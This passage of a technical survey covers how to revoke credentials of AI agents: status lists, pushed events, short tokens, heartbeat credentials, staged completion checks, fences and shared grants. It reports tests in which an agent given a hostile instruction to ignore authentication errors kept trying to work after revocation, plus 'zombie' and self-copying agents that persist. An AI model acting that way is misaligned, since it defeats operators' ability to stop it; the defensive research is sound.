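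Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, considered doing without these queries. They designed signed tokens that a service could verify by itself, but concluded that purely offline checking makes revocation "extremely hard or even impossible". In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to plan a trip, and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight agent. The user can stop the whole process by revoking the coordinator's token, provided that the airline follows the chain of grants and finds that the first is no longer valid. They think an online check is usually worth the delay because network access is widely available.

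Following the chain requires more queries, because the airline has to check both the coordinator's grant and the flight agent's. If different organisations keep those records, the airline has to be able to reach both.

OAuth also has a revocation endpoint, an address where a program can ask the issuer to cancel a token. Cancelling the token updates only the issuer's records, so a gateway that checks just the token's signature and expiry date will still accept it.

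### Status lists

A status list gives every token its own position in a long row of bits. The issuer writes that position into the token and sets the bit there to 1 if it revokes the token. The issuer then compresses, signs and publishes the list. To check a token, a gateway downloads the list and looks up the token's bit. Unlike the filters in CRLite, the list needs no corrections for false positives, because no two tokens share a position.

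Web certificates don't contain such a number. Smith, Dickinson and Seamons proposed adding one in 2020, and *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) cites that proposal as a forerunner of its own design. It justifies the design partly by the web's problems with large CRLs and OCSP's privacy, and suggests using status lists instead of introspection for access tokens.

Their specification is close to becoming a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has approved it, and in November 2026 its editors were preparing it for publication. In May 2025, the web standards body W3C made a similar design a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. That design is for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements such as a licence or a diploma. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) sets a minimum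 of 131,072 entries, or 16 KB before compression, so that each credential is hidden among many others.

Looker and colleagues compared the size of a compressed status list for one million tokens with that of a compressed list of revoked identifiers, which works like a CRL:

| Share of tokens revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
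| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |
| 100% | 144 bytes | 15.3 MB |

Schanck ran a similar simulation with one million entries and 1% revoked. Three compression methods produced average sizes of 10.2, 11.1 and 12.8 kB, close to the entropy minimum of 10.1 kB. Mass revocation is much less of a problem for a status list than it was for CRLs. Cloudflare's revocations after Heartbleed made GlobalSign's CRL more than 200 times as large, but a status list with 1% of its tokens revoked can grow only about ninefold, however many more the issuer revokes.

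How long a revoked token keeps working depends on how often the issuer publishes a list and how long gateways keep it. Each list can carry an expiry time, after which nobody may rely on it, and a suggested interval before checking for a new version. That interval is 12 hours in the specification's sample list, the same as Firefox's interval for CRLite updates. An issuer of agent tokens could set it to a few minutes.

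A gateway can count the interval from when it downloads the list or from when the issuer signed it, and counting from the download can double the window. Suppose an issuer publishes a list every five minutes and revokes a token just after publishing one. A gateway downloads that list almost five minutes later. If it counts five minutes from the download, it won't see the revocation until nearly ten minutes after it happened. If it counts from the signing, it will fetch the new list almost at once, for a window of about five minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download because it spreads out the requests, but suggest counting from the signing for critical uses.

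A status list can also mark a token as suspended, which web certificates don't allow. But anyone who can download the list and knows a token's position in it can follow that token's status. For example, a supplier that once dealt with an agent could keep checking whether its owner had suspended it.

The issuer sees which gateway downloads a list but not which token the gateway looks up. An issuer could still track its tokens by giving each one a separate list. Gateways that handle many tokens could notice this, because they would download almost as many lists as they have tokens. Outsiders may also be able to estimate how many tokens an issuer has and how many it revokes, unless the issuer adds decoy entries.

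### Pushed security events

In the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, an issuer sends a signed message to subscribed services when something changes. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines message types, including one for when a user's session ends. A gateway that receives this message can refuse the session's tokens even if they have not expired.

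As with Chrome's CRLSets, the information arrives before anyone presents the credential, so no query delays a call or reveals it to the issuer. But Google sends Chrome a list of current revocations, while an event describes a single change, so a gateway that was offline has to collect the events it missed. Subscribers also learn about revocations that may not concern them, such as a company cutting off an agent they had not heard from in months.

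The window can be very short if the messages arrive promptly and gateways act on them. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on tool gateways that delivery alone does not stop an agent. They also cite Global Token Revocation, an unfinished IETF draft dated February 2026. It would let a company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, ask another service to revoke every token that service has issued for one user. That could help after a theft such as the one at Context AI, when the tokens a company needs to cancel belong to someone else's system.

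Ganesan instead proposes that the software guarding an agent's keys subscribe to the identity provider's events and destroy the keys when it receives notice of a revocation. The access tokens in his design work only with proof of the key, so the agent could no longer use a token it already had, and gateways would not need to receive the notice. But an attacker who controlled the agent's network connection could block the notice, much as the thief in the café blocked OCSP queries. The token's short lifetime would then limit the damage.

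His design can also start a revocation without a human decision. Every signature includes a counter, and if the counter fails to increase, a service revokes the credential because someone may have copied the key. This would help when nobody has noticed a theft, which was the main cause of delay in the Drift and Context AI cases.

### Tokens that last minutes

An issuer can give an agent a token that lasts five minutes and revoke its access by refusing to renew the token. The gateway checks only the signature and expiry time, so the agent can keep its access for at most five minutes after the issuer decides to revoke it. The issuer learns from renewal requests that the agent is still working, but not which tools it calls.

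The agent depends on the issuer much more than a website depends on its CA. A site with a six-day certificate could easily survive Let's Encrypt's two-and-a-half-hour outage in May 2026. An outage of that length at an issuer of five-minute tokens would stop every agent that relied on it, most within the first few minutes.

In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide index of agents and say that credentials lasting under five minutes allow "sub-second revocation". Expiry alone can't revoke a credential that quickly, because a thief who steals a fresh five-minute credential can use it for almost five minutes. Their design also includes status lists, but a gateway would have to download a new list every second to achieve sub-second revocation. This speed is a goal of the project, and the paper reports no measurement of it.

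### Agent certificates

Some proposals give agents X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use, and keep the addresses where a client can check whether a certificate has been revoked. Liu and colleagues cite one such proposal, Chris Hood's *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension*, dated June 2026. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it expires after about six months unless its author replaces it.

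Putting an address in the certificate is the easy part. Gateways would also have to use it, which most browsers did not do reliably.

### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) addresses "zombie agents", which keep working after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Deochake describes a coding assistant that sends out 50 agents to repair a company's software and then begins to produce insecure code. The operator stops the assistant, but the 50 agents keep installing its changes, using access tokens that last an hour.

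In his scheme, an agent's credential works only with a recent signed message, or heartbeat, from its parent, the agent that created it:

1. The parent creates a key for each child and a credential that ties the child to the parent's heartbeat key, which the parent uses only for signing heartbeats.
2. Time is divided into numbered ten-second periods. In each one, the parent signs the current number and sends the result to its children.
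3. When a child calls a tool, the gateway sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The gateway uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent. It then verifies the parent's signature, the tie between parent and child, and the child's signature.

The operator revokes the whole group by stopping the parent. The children's last heartbeat soon becomes too old, so no message has to reach them or the gateway. Must-Staple also relied on recent proof, but here the proof comes from the parent instead of the issuer, so the issuer can be offline.

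The revocation window *W* has a fixed upper limit:

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + *ε*

*W*max is the greatest age at which a gateway accepts a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the time between heartbeats, and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. With the recommended values of 30 seconds for *W*max and 10 seconds for Δ*h*, the limit is 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

The interval between heartbeats adds to the window because the gateway counts whole periods. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat for the period from 12:00:00 to 12:00:10, and the operator stops the parent before the period ends. The gateway accepts this heartbeat during that period and the next three, then refuses it from 12:00:40. The window is therefore 40 seconds if the parent stopped right after signing at 12:00:00, but 31 seconds if it stopped at 12:00:09. A gateway whose clock is one second slow would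 accept the heartbeat for one second longer.

### What did the heartbeat tests find?

Deochake tested the protocol with agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to read files, review code and query databases. The largest test had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he stopped the top agent, gateways refused all 48 others within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for his settings. Agents at the bottom lost access about as quickly as the coordinators. The delay does not accumulate from level to level, but the gateway has to verify more signatures for agents further down.

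In a smaller test, he stopped the agent in charge of five workers. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that, though an agent can do considerable damage in 48 calls. The paper's abstract mentions "zero post-revocation tool calls" in a related test, but that counts only calls made after the window has closed.

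In the related test, an agent had received a hostile instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only protection was a filter on its inputs and outputs, the agent made 20 calls after its revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still tried to continue, but the gateway refused all ten attempts. This is an advantage of checking credentials outside the agent, and any of the other schemes would share it if the gateway had been notified of the revocation.

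Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction in the window compared with OAuth. He gets this by dividing 3,600 seconds, the full life of a one-hour token that nobody revokes, by 40. The result depends heavily on what he compares heartbeats with:

| Compared with | Longest window | Reduction from heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens left to expire | 3,600 seconds | 90-fold |
| 15-minute tokens left to expire | 900 seconds | 22.5-fold |
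| Five-minute certificates left to expire | 300 seconds | 7.5-fold |
| Introspection on every call, issuer reachable | Almost none | None |

Heartbeats are most useful when the gateway cannot reach the issuer, because introspection then gives no answer and a saved status list gets older. Deochake used two-second periods and cut a child off from the network after one heartbeat. The child lost access after eight seconds, as the formula predicts.

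### What heartbeats depend on

The parent's heartbeat key must stay secret. A thief who copied it could keep signing new heartbeats until gateways received notice over the network that the key was revoked, so the system would face the usual problems of revocation. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. A thief who steals only a child's key gains much less, because that key stops working soon after the operator stops the parent.

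Gateways also need roughly correct clocks. If a gateway's clock is slow, old heartbeats look recent and the window grows, while a fast clock makes the gateway refuse agents too early. An ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day without correction, so losing the network for a day would hardly matter. An attacker who could set the clock back would be a greater concern. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers that depends less on correct clocks. Each machine measures the time since it sent its own last heartbeat, using a clock that only moves forward.

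The scheme is less convincing when an operator wants to stop one child and keep its siblings running. Deochake says the parent can stop sending heartbeats to that child. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could keep working if a sibling passed on a copy. In one of the distribution methods he suggests, agents forward heartbeats to each other.

Saved heartbeats cause a similar problem. In his simulation, gateways wrongly refuse 0.15% of legitimate attempts when 10% of messages are lost. Giving children heartbeats for the next three periods in advance reduces this to 0.01%. But a child could use these saved heartbeats after the parent stopped, which would extend the window by up to 30 seconds, to 70 seconds.

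Finally, gateways have to enforce the check. Deochake suggests extending ordinary OAuth tokens to about 24 hours, because the heartbeats will limit their use. A gateway that does not support heartbeats might check only the expiry date and accept the token all day, which would make it less safe than it was with shorter tokens. Browsers other than Firefox similarly did not enforce Must-Staple, but that mark did not extend a certificate's lifetime.

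Deochake ran his benchmarks on one workstation and simulated wide-area network delays, so the protocol's behaviour across real data centres is unknown. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that heartbeats can revoke a whole hierarchy, but only under the stated assumptions about clocks and keys.

### Agents with more than one parent

Heartbeat credentials assume that each agent has one parent. But in a large organisation, the sales and legal departments might both authorise the same research agent. If sales withdraws its permission, the agent should still be able to work for legal.

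*VERA* (2026), a proposal for workflows that cross company boundaries, revokes a particular grant from one party to another instead of the agent's whole credential. An agent keeps its access as long as it has at least one unbroken chain of grants from a recognised authority.

Under this rule, a system has to consider simultaneous revocations together. Withdrawing only the sales grant or only the legal grant does not stop the agent. If the system worked out the effect of each revocation separately and added the results, it would leave the agent running after both departments had withdrawn their grants.

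### What would a million agents cost to check?

Suppose that one issuer serves a million agents, each making ten tool calls a minute. Introspection on every call would produce:

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 167,000 queries a second

That is somewhat more than Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled at its peak, when Akamai answered most requests from saved copies and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled only 15,000 a second. Using saved copies in the same way would lengthen the revocation window for agents, so the issuer's own servers would have to handle about 11 times as many queries as Let's Encrypt's did.

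If the agents had five-minute tokens instead, the issuer would have to renew:

1,000,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,300 tokens a second

The table compares the other schemes on the same basis. It assumes 1,000 gateways. For pushed events, it also assumes that the issuer revokes 1% of the tokens each day and informs every gateway.

| Scheme | Messages a second | Who handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection on every call | 167,000 | Issuer |
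| Introspection with answers saved for 30 seconds | Up to 33,000 | Issuer |
| Five-minute tokens | 3,300 | Issuer |
| 40-second tokens | 25,000 | Issuer |
| Pushed events | 116 | Issuer |
| Status list downloaded every minute | 17 | Issuer or a content delivery network |
| Heartbeats every ten seconds | 100,000 | Parent agents |

The status list produces the least traffic by far. With 1% of tokens revoked, all 1,000 gateways together would download about 230 KB a second. Heartbeats produce many messages, but each is only 168 bytes and no central server has to send them. The gateways would also have to verify a combined 167,000 proofs a second. Deochake's test server handled more than 18,000 a second, so verification would take the equivalent of about nine such servers.

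Ten calls a minute may be too low an estimate. The five workers in Deochake's test each made about 47 calls a minute after he stopped their parent. A million agents working at that rate would need about 780,000 introspection queries a second. The number of introspection queries grows with the agents' call rate, while token renewals and the other schemes' communication with the issuer do not.

Most organisations are much smaller than this. A company with 1,000 agents making ten calls a minute would need only about 167 queries a second, which an ordinary server can handle. Load is a weak reason for such a company to avoid introspection, but it matters more to a large platform that issues tokens for many customers' agents.

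### Long tasks and limits on use

One objection to quick expiry is that agents may work for hours. If an agent's token expires during a transfer of records, the agent might leave the transfer half finished.

A token can expire before the agent's task ends if the agent can renew it. An agent working for eight hours with five-minute tokens would use 96 of them, and the issuer could stop it by refusing any renewal. A job that waits overnight in a queue can obtain its token when it starts. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a broker that issues credentials when an agent needs them and limits them to one task and to the permissions the application is allowed to have.

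The harder problem is how the agent renews its token. South notes that renewal should not give the agent more access than it needs. If the agent uses a refresh token that lasts for months, a thief who copies it can also use it to get new access tokens, as in the Drift attack. The refresh token needs its own revocation check, which is easier because only the issuer has to make it.

A time limit is also a poor measure of what a fast agent can do, because the agent can do far more than a person in the same time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second could make 6,000 unauthorised calls in a 60-second revocation window.

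One alternative is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. Subramanian and Sengupta's tokens can include quotas and spending limits, and an issuer could similarly cap the number of calls. An agent making ten calls a minute would use up a 50-call token in five minutes. If someone took over the agent and made 100 calls a second, the token would run out in half a second. A five-minute token with no call limit would allow 30,000 calls at that rate.

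Limiting the number of calls does not limit the harm each call can do, since a single call might delete a database. The gateways must also keep count, and if ten of them accept the same 50-call token but count separately, an attacker can make up to 500 calls. To prevent that, either the gateways must share a count, which means contacting a central service on every call, or the issuer must make each token valid at only one gateway.

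## Does a delivered revocation stop an agent?

A delivered revocation does not necessarily stop an agent. A tool gateway that relies on a saved copy of the grant can keep accepting the credential after the issuer has recorded the revocation and received confirmation that its message arrived. Even when every gateway refuses the credential, another service may still finish work it accepted earlier. Researchers produced both failures deliberately in 2026, so their experiments show how the failures happen but not how often.

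### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues number the stages of a revocation from C0 to C5 in their study of tool gateways. Suppose a company's login service revokes an agent's access and sends a message to a receiver, a program that passes such messages to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| C0: issuer committed | The login service has recorded the revocation | Login service |
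| C1: queued | It has saved a signed message to send | Login service |
| C2: transport acknowledged | The receiver has replied that the message arrived | Login service |
| C3: persisted | The receiver has verified and saved the message | Receiver |
| C4: gateway enforced | Every gateway has saved the refusal and returned a receipt | Gateways |
| C5: effect prevented | No call through those gateways has changed anything during a set period | The tools and data stores |

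For a grant *e*, a set of gateways *g* and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete if:

C0(*e*) and, for every *g*, C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

C1 to C3 do not appear in the condition because they only record progress. C5 checks C4, since a faulty gateway might return a receipt and still let calls through.

Nobody can tell from the stages up to C3 whether a revocation worked. The argument compares two possible runs:

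1. In both runs, the login service records the same revocation, and the receiver acknowledges and saves the same message.
2. In one run, the receiver passes the message to every gateway, and they all refuse the agent.
3. In the other, the link to one gateway fails. That gateway still has the old grant, accepts a call and lets the agent change a file.
4. A monitor that sees only C0 to C3 has identical evidence in both runs, so it must give the same verdict. "Complete" would be wrong for the run with the broken link, and "not complete" would be wrong for the other.

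The monitor needs either evidence from the gateways or the tools, or a guarantee about how gateways behave when messages fail. Tokens that soon expire unless the issuer renews them provide one such guarantee.

### What happened when one link failed?

Liu and colleagues set up this situation on 16 Amazon cloud servers. Eight ran gateways. The other eight ran the login software Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls and a program that controlled the fault. Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8.

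The 225 calls came from a record of agents working on MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. The researchers replaced each original action with a simple, reversible change, either writing a file or adding a database row. They counted the effects by inspecting the files and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

They ran 30 rounds, each with three phases. In the normal phase, both receivers passed the revocation on to their gateways. In the fault phase, a firewall rule stopped receiver B from contacting its four gateways but left all other traffic alone. Receiver B could still get messages from Keycloak, and its gateways could still take calls and reach the tools. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and let receiver B deliver the message. Every round had the same result:

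| Phase | Receiver B saved the message? | Receipts from its gateways | Calls accepted | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Fault | Yes | 0 | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| Recovery | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 |

Keycloak had correctly recorded the message as delivered. Over the 30 rounds, the fault let 3,360 calls through. A repeat on a separate set of 16 servers produced the same totals.

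The share of calls accepted, 49.78%, follows from the layout of the test. The program dealt the calls out to the gateways in turn, so each of receiver B's four gateways got 28:

4 × 28 ÷ 225 = 49.78%

If the fault had cut off only two of those gateways, they would have accepted 56 calls, or 24.9%. The researchers calculated this figure before the test, and the rounds had no random elements. Repeating them showed that the setup was reliable, but not how often such links fail in real companies.

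The problem also occurred outside the researchers' own gateway software. They repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for access decisions, and blocked updates to the copy that handled file calls. That copy accepted all 112 file calls.

### How did live agents respond?

Because replayed calls cannot show what an agent does after a refusal, Liu and colleagues also ran MCPMark's own agent, unmodified, with the language model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each of three conditions: its access stayed active, a revocation reached the gateway, or a revocation stopped at the receiver. Each revocation came after the agent's first tool call had finished but before the agent saw the result.

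| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on stored data | 0 | 145 |

The agents had no more work to do at the start of the faulty runs than in the other runs. An agent that was refused typically gave up within a couple of calls, while one that met no refusal made about 19 more. The number of calls therefore depended partly on the revocation itself, so the ratio of 344 to 31 does not measure how much more dangerous the fault was.

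Only four of the 60 runs completed their task, so most of the changes came from runs that failed. An agent can therefore alter data after its access should have ended even if it fails at its task. The test used one model and ten tasks, and other agents might persist longer or stop sooner.

### Can a second route repair a missed delivery?

Keycloak also lets a receiver collect waiting messages itself, which worked in the tests when the message was still waiting. But once the receiver acknowledges a message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer offers it, so asking again does not help if the broken link is between the receiver and its gateways.

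Liu and colleagues simulated other repairs with 1,000 gateways. In one design, the issuer sends each revocation directly, and gateways that miss it can recover it from other gateways or a shared log. In a simpler design, every gateway checks the log every ten seconds. The researchers set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway before running the comparison:

| Gateways whose direct messages were blocked | Design | Calls wrongly accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway |
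|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct messages and repair | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Checking the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Direct messages and repair | 1.66 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Checking the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, the repair design exceeded its message limit by 17%, which the researchers reported as a failure. It still let through about a thirtieth as many calls as checking the log did. A company that could handle the extra messages might reasonably choose it, provided its repair routes did not fail along with the direct ones. In the simulation, the repair routes were always available.

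Heartbeats and expiring tokens also failed the comparison, partly because they leave no record that a particular revocation arrived. An auditor could fairly object to the missing record, but it does not mean that these methods fail to stop agents.

### Who checks that the credential has stopped working?

Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that collects the missing evidence. For each revocation, it starts with a fixed list of gateways, a list of calls to watch and an observation period. It reports completion only when the period has ended, every gateway has returned a receipt, and every listed call has a recorded refusal and no effect. If a gateway accepts a call, the monitor reports a violation, which a later receipt cannot erase.

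The researchers tried three rules on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports of success, treating C4 as completion gave five, and the monitor gave none. The same people defined completion, wrote the cases and built the monitor, so the result mainly confirms that the monitor follows their definition. The monitor also cannot detect a gateway that is missing from its list.

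The web had nothing like these receipts. A CA could show that it had put a certificate on its CRL, but nobody collected proof that browsers had stopped accepting that certificate. People learned about enforcement from occasional tests by outsiders, such as the Northeastern browser tests of 2015 and Huston and Damas's advertisement experiment of 2022. Such tests show how browsers usually behave, but RSA could not have learned from them in 2013 that some browsers still accepted the certificate it had revoked for McAfee's store.

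CRLite did not close this gap. Liu and colleagues classify both it and status lists as ways to distribute revocations. Mozilla's usage data come closer to a receipt because they show what share of checks CRLite could answer, but they do not confirm that every copy of Firefox refuses a particular certificate.

A company that knows its own gateways can collect a receipt from each one, which a CA could not have done with every browser. Liu and colleagues' monitor took 3.8 seconds to save 1,024 receipts one at a time on a single machine. In an open environment, an issuer without a full list of gateways cannot tell whose receipt is missing.

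### Work that outlasts the credential

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it after it learns of the revocation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the further an operation has progressed, the less revocation can prevent. Revocation can stop an agent from reading a file tomorrow, but it cannot recall a report the agent has already sent. If the agent has submitted a request to another service, only that service can cancel it.

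Sometimes the user can't tell how far an operation got before the revocation. Suppose an agent orders a laptop, the connection times out, and the user then revokes the agent's access. The agent can no longer try again, but the shop may have accepted the original order, so the user has to ask the shop. If the user instead assumes that the order failed and gives the job to another agent, the user may end up with two laptops.

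In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reproduced the problem in widely used software. One test used Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many machines. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create a settings file just after Kubernetes had checked its permission. He then deleted the permission and confirmed that Kubernetes refused a new request. When the paused request was released, it still created the file in all 30 trials. With a second permission check after the pause, it never did.

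Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages between programs, confirmed the removal of a permission before all its servers had applied the change. In all ten trials, a server that lagged behind still accepted a write. Waiting for every server prevented this, but a write that had passed its permission check before the change could still go through afterwards. In the terms used for agents, even full enforcement at C4 did not guarantee C5.

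Santos-Grueiro closed both gaps with a fence, which refuses new uses of the old permission and waits for writes already in progress under it to finish. With the fence, none of the ten unauthorised writes got through after it reported success. Unrelated writes could continue, but total throughput fell by 15–19% on a test system with three servers. The tests relied on artificial pauses at a point that a request normally passes quickly. An agent's job can wait in a queue for hours, which leaves much more time for someone to revoke the permission behind it.

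*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent's work continues after the agent has stopped. In a concrete version of the paper's counterexample, a sales department's agent reserves a conference room and queues a message asking a separate booking program to confirm the reservation. The department then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. The booking program still reads the queued message and confirms the room, because it uses its own credential and doesn't need the agent's token.

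### A cut, a fence and an account of work in transit

Zhu and Wang's remedy starts from the root, the original grant on which all the agent's work depends. They want to establish that no unfinished work can still use that grant, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. The procedure has four parts:

1. **Cut the root.** The issuer retires the grant, so that nobody can create or extend permissions under it. In the same step, it fixes the list of messages that have been sent between services under the grant.
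2. **Fence each service.** Every service that can carry out a protected action starts refusing work that depends on the retired grant. If it accepted an action before its fence was in place, the action stands and the service issues a receipt for it.
3. **Account for work in transit.** Each message has its own number and must end in exactly one way. Another service accepts it as a job that the procedure also tracks, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
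4. **Give a verdict.** The result is "quiescent" if all the evidence is present and no work remains, "not quiescent" if some work is known to remain, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns a missing answer into a success.

In the conference room example, the cut alone would not stop the confirmation, because it was already in the queue. The fence at the venue's reservation service would refuse it. If the confirmation arrived before the fence did, the booking would stand, and someone would have to cancel it separately.

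The account of messages is necessary because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Even a queue's own counters can mislead. Santos-Grueiro cleared a queue in the messaging system NATS and saw zero messages stored or pending, but a program that had already taken a message from it still published the result in all 30 trials. Zhu and Wang therefore require three lists to match:

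messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages with a final outcome

Comparing totals would not be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

They tested the design with a worker process that had already scheduled an action when the attempt to stop it began:

| Steps taken | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and root cut | 1 of 1 |
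| Cancellation, root cut and fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart or with a process using old data | 0 of 2 |

The late action was the same in the first three rows, so the fence accounts for the difference. All 17 cases in the full set had the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide errors. But the tests ran on local processes with dummy actions and contacted no outside service. They support the logic of the procedure but don't show that real booking systems, queues and payment services could follow it.

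The guarantee depends on nine assumptions. The hardest to meet in practice is probably that the issuer has a complete list of the services and message channels the agent's work can reach. Every protected action must also pass through a fence, and every job must carry a record of the grant it depends on. The procedure finishes only if services eventually respond and messages eventually reach an outcome.

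If a service offers neither a fence nor a full account of its unfinished work, the verdict stays indeterminate. An agent that uses many outside tools would often get that verdict today. For example, the Model Context Protocol's draft extension for long tasks treats cancellation as a request, which a server can acknowledge while some of the underlying work continues.

### Which agents should a revocation stop?

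A revocation can also stop agents that are still needed. Suppose the research agent shared by sales and legal has passed some of its work to a translation agent. If sales withdraws its grant, a system that revokes everything below that grant would stop both agents, even though legal still wants them to work.

The rule in *VERA*, which needs only one unbroken chain of grants, avoids this:

agents to stop = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

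Here *G* is the whole network of grants, *e* is the withdrawn grant, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace their authority to a recognised source. The research and translation agents can still trace their authority through legal, so neither stops. If legal had never authorised the research agent, both would stop.

The researchers replayed withdrawals in 25 test workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for programs that combine several agents. In 320 of these withdrawals, the agent had a second valid grant. Revoking the whole subtree stopped the agent every time, while *VERA* kept it running every time. *VERA*'s perfect score was guaranteed because the test counted its rule as the correct answer. The more useful finding is that 13 of the 25 workflows contained a shared agent, though the researchers had designed the workflows themselves.

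A company that can revoke only the agents in its own records misses any agent at a supplier that depended on the withdrawn grant. This happened in all 880 test withdrawals that should have stopped an agent in another organisation. In random networks, handling simultaneous withdrawals one at a time also missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tested.

*VERA*'s rule fits cases where either department's permission is enough. But if a payment needs approval from both sales and finance, losing either approval should stop it. Zhu and Wang cover both cases by recording every combination of grants that would authorize a job, as well as the combination the job used.

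Their record also determines what happens to jobs that the research agent started for sales. Legal's grant allows the agent to keep working, but it does not automatically cover a sales job still in a queue. That job must get a fresh authorisation under legal's grant, limited to the same action. Otherwise the shared agent could keep using the permission that sales withdrew.

An issuer needs more than a list of current permissions to make these decisions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) proves that two histories can produce identical permissions and still require opposite decisions after the same revocation. For example, a research agent may have access to contract files because sales and legal both granted it, or because only sales did. If sales withdraws its grant, the agent should keep access in the first case and lose it in the second. The researchers also had language models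 track such histories, and the models sometimes answered wrongly even from a correct record, which is a good reason to leave the calculation to ordinary software.

Agents that copy or modify themselves make the network of grants harder to follow. A copy may be offline when someone revokes the original, then return with a saved grant. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes that services check a copy's whole line of descent before each protected action, so the revocation doesn't have to reach the copy. The copy can continue only if it receives a new grant from an independent source. But the design allows each agent only one parent, so it could not represent the research agent that sales and legal share.

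## Should a service refuse an agent whose status it cannot check?

When a tool gateway checks an agent's credential with the issuer, it sometimes gets no answer. It must then either accept a call from an agent whose access may have ended or refuse a call that is probably legitimate. Most browsers accepted the certificate when they got no answer, so a thief could use a revoked certificate by blocking the query. A gateway's choice should depend on how much harm each mistake would do and whether the agent or a thief could have blocked the answer.

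### When does refusing cost less?

Let *B* be the loss from refusing a valid agent, *L* the loss from serving a revoked one, and *p* the probability that the issuer has revoked the credential. Accepting the call costs *pL* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The gateway should therefore refuse when:

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongly refused call costs $2 in delay and staff time, while a call from a revoked agent does $100 of damage. Refusing then costs less on average than accepting if the probability that the agent has been revoked is above 2/102, or about 2%.

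Suppose also that 0.1% of the credentials presented to the gateway are revoked. If checks fail at random, they fail equally often for valid and revoked credentials, so a credential whose check fails still has a 0.1% chance of being revoked. Accepting the call costs 10 cents on average and refusing it costs almost $2, so the gateway should accept.

The result changes if 1% of checks on valid credentials fail but an attacker blocks every check on a revoked one. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 use revoked credentials, and none of those checks gets an answer. Another 999 checks fail among the 99,900 valid calls. The probability that an unanswered check concerns a revoked credential is:

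100 ÷ (100 + 999) ≈ 9.1%

Accepting now costs about $9.10 on average and refusing costs $1.82, so the gateway should refuse. A missing answer is evidence of revocation if the credential's holder can prevent the answer from arriving.

Few real cases are this extreme, because an agent whose task has ended has no reason to block anything. With these figures, refusing becomes the better choice once about 20% of checks on revoked credentials go unanswered. An unreliable status service also makes a thief's interference harder to distinguish from ordinary failures. If 10% of checks on valid credentials failed, roughly the share of Firefox's OCSP queries that timed out in the winter of 2019–20, the probability would be only 1% even if attackers blocked every check, and the gateway should accept the call.

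The answer also depends on what the agent is trying to do:

| Loss from serving a revoked agent | Threshold | If checks fail at random (0.1%) | If attackers block checks (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 16.7% | Accept | Accept |
| $100 | 2% | Accept | Refuse |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | Refuse | Refuse |

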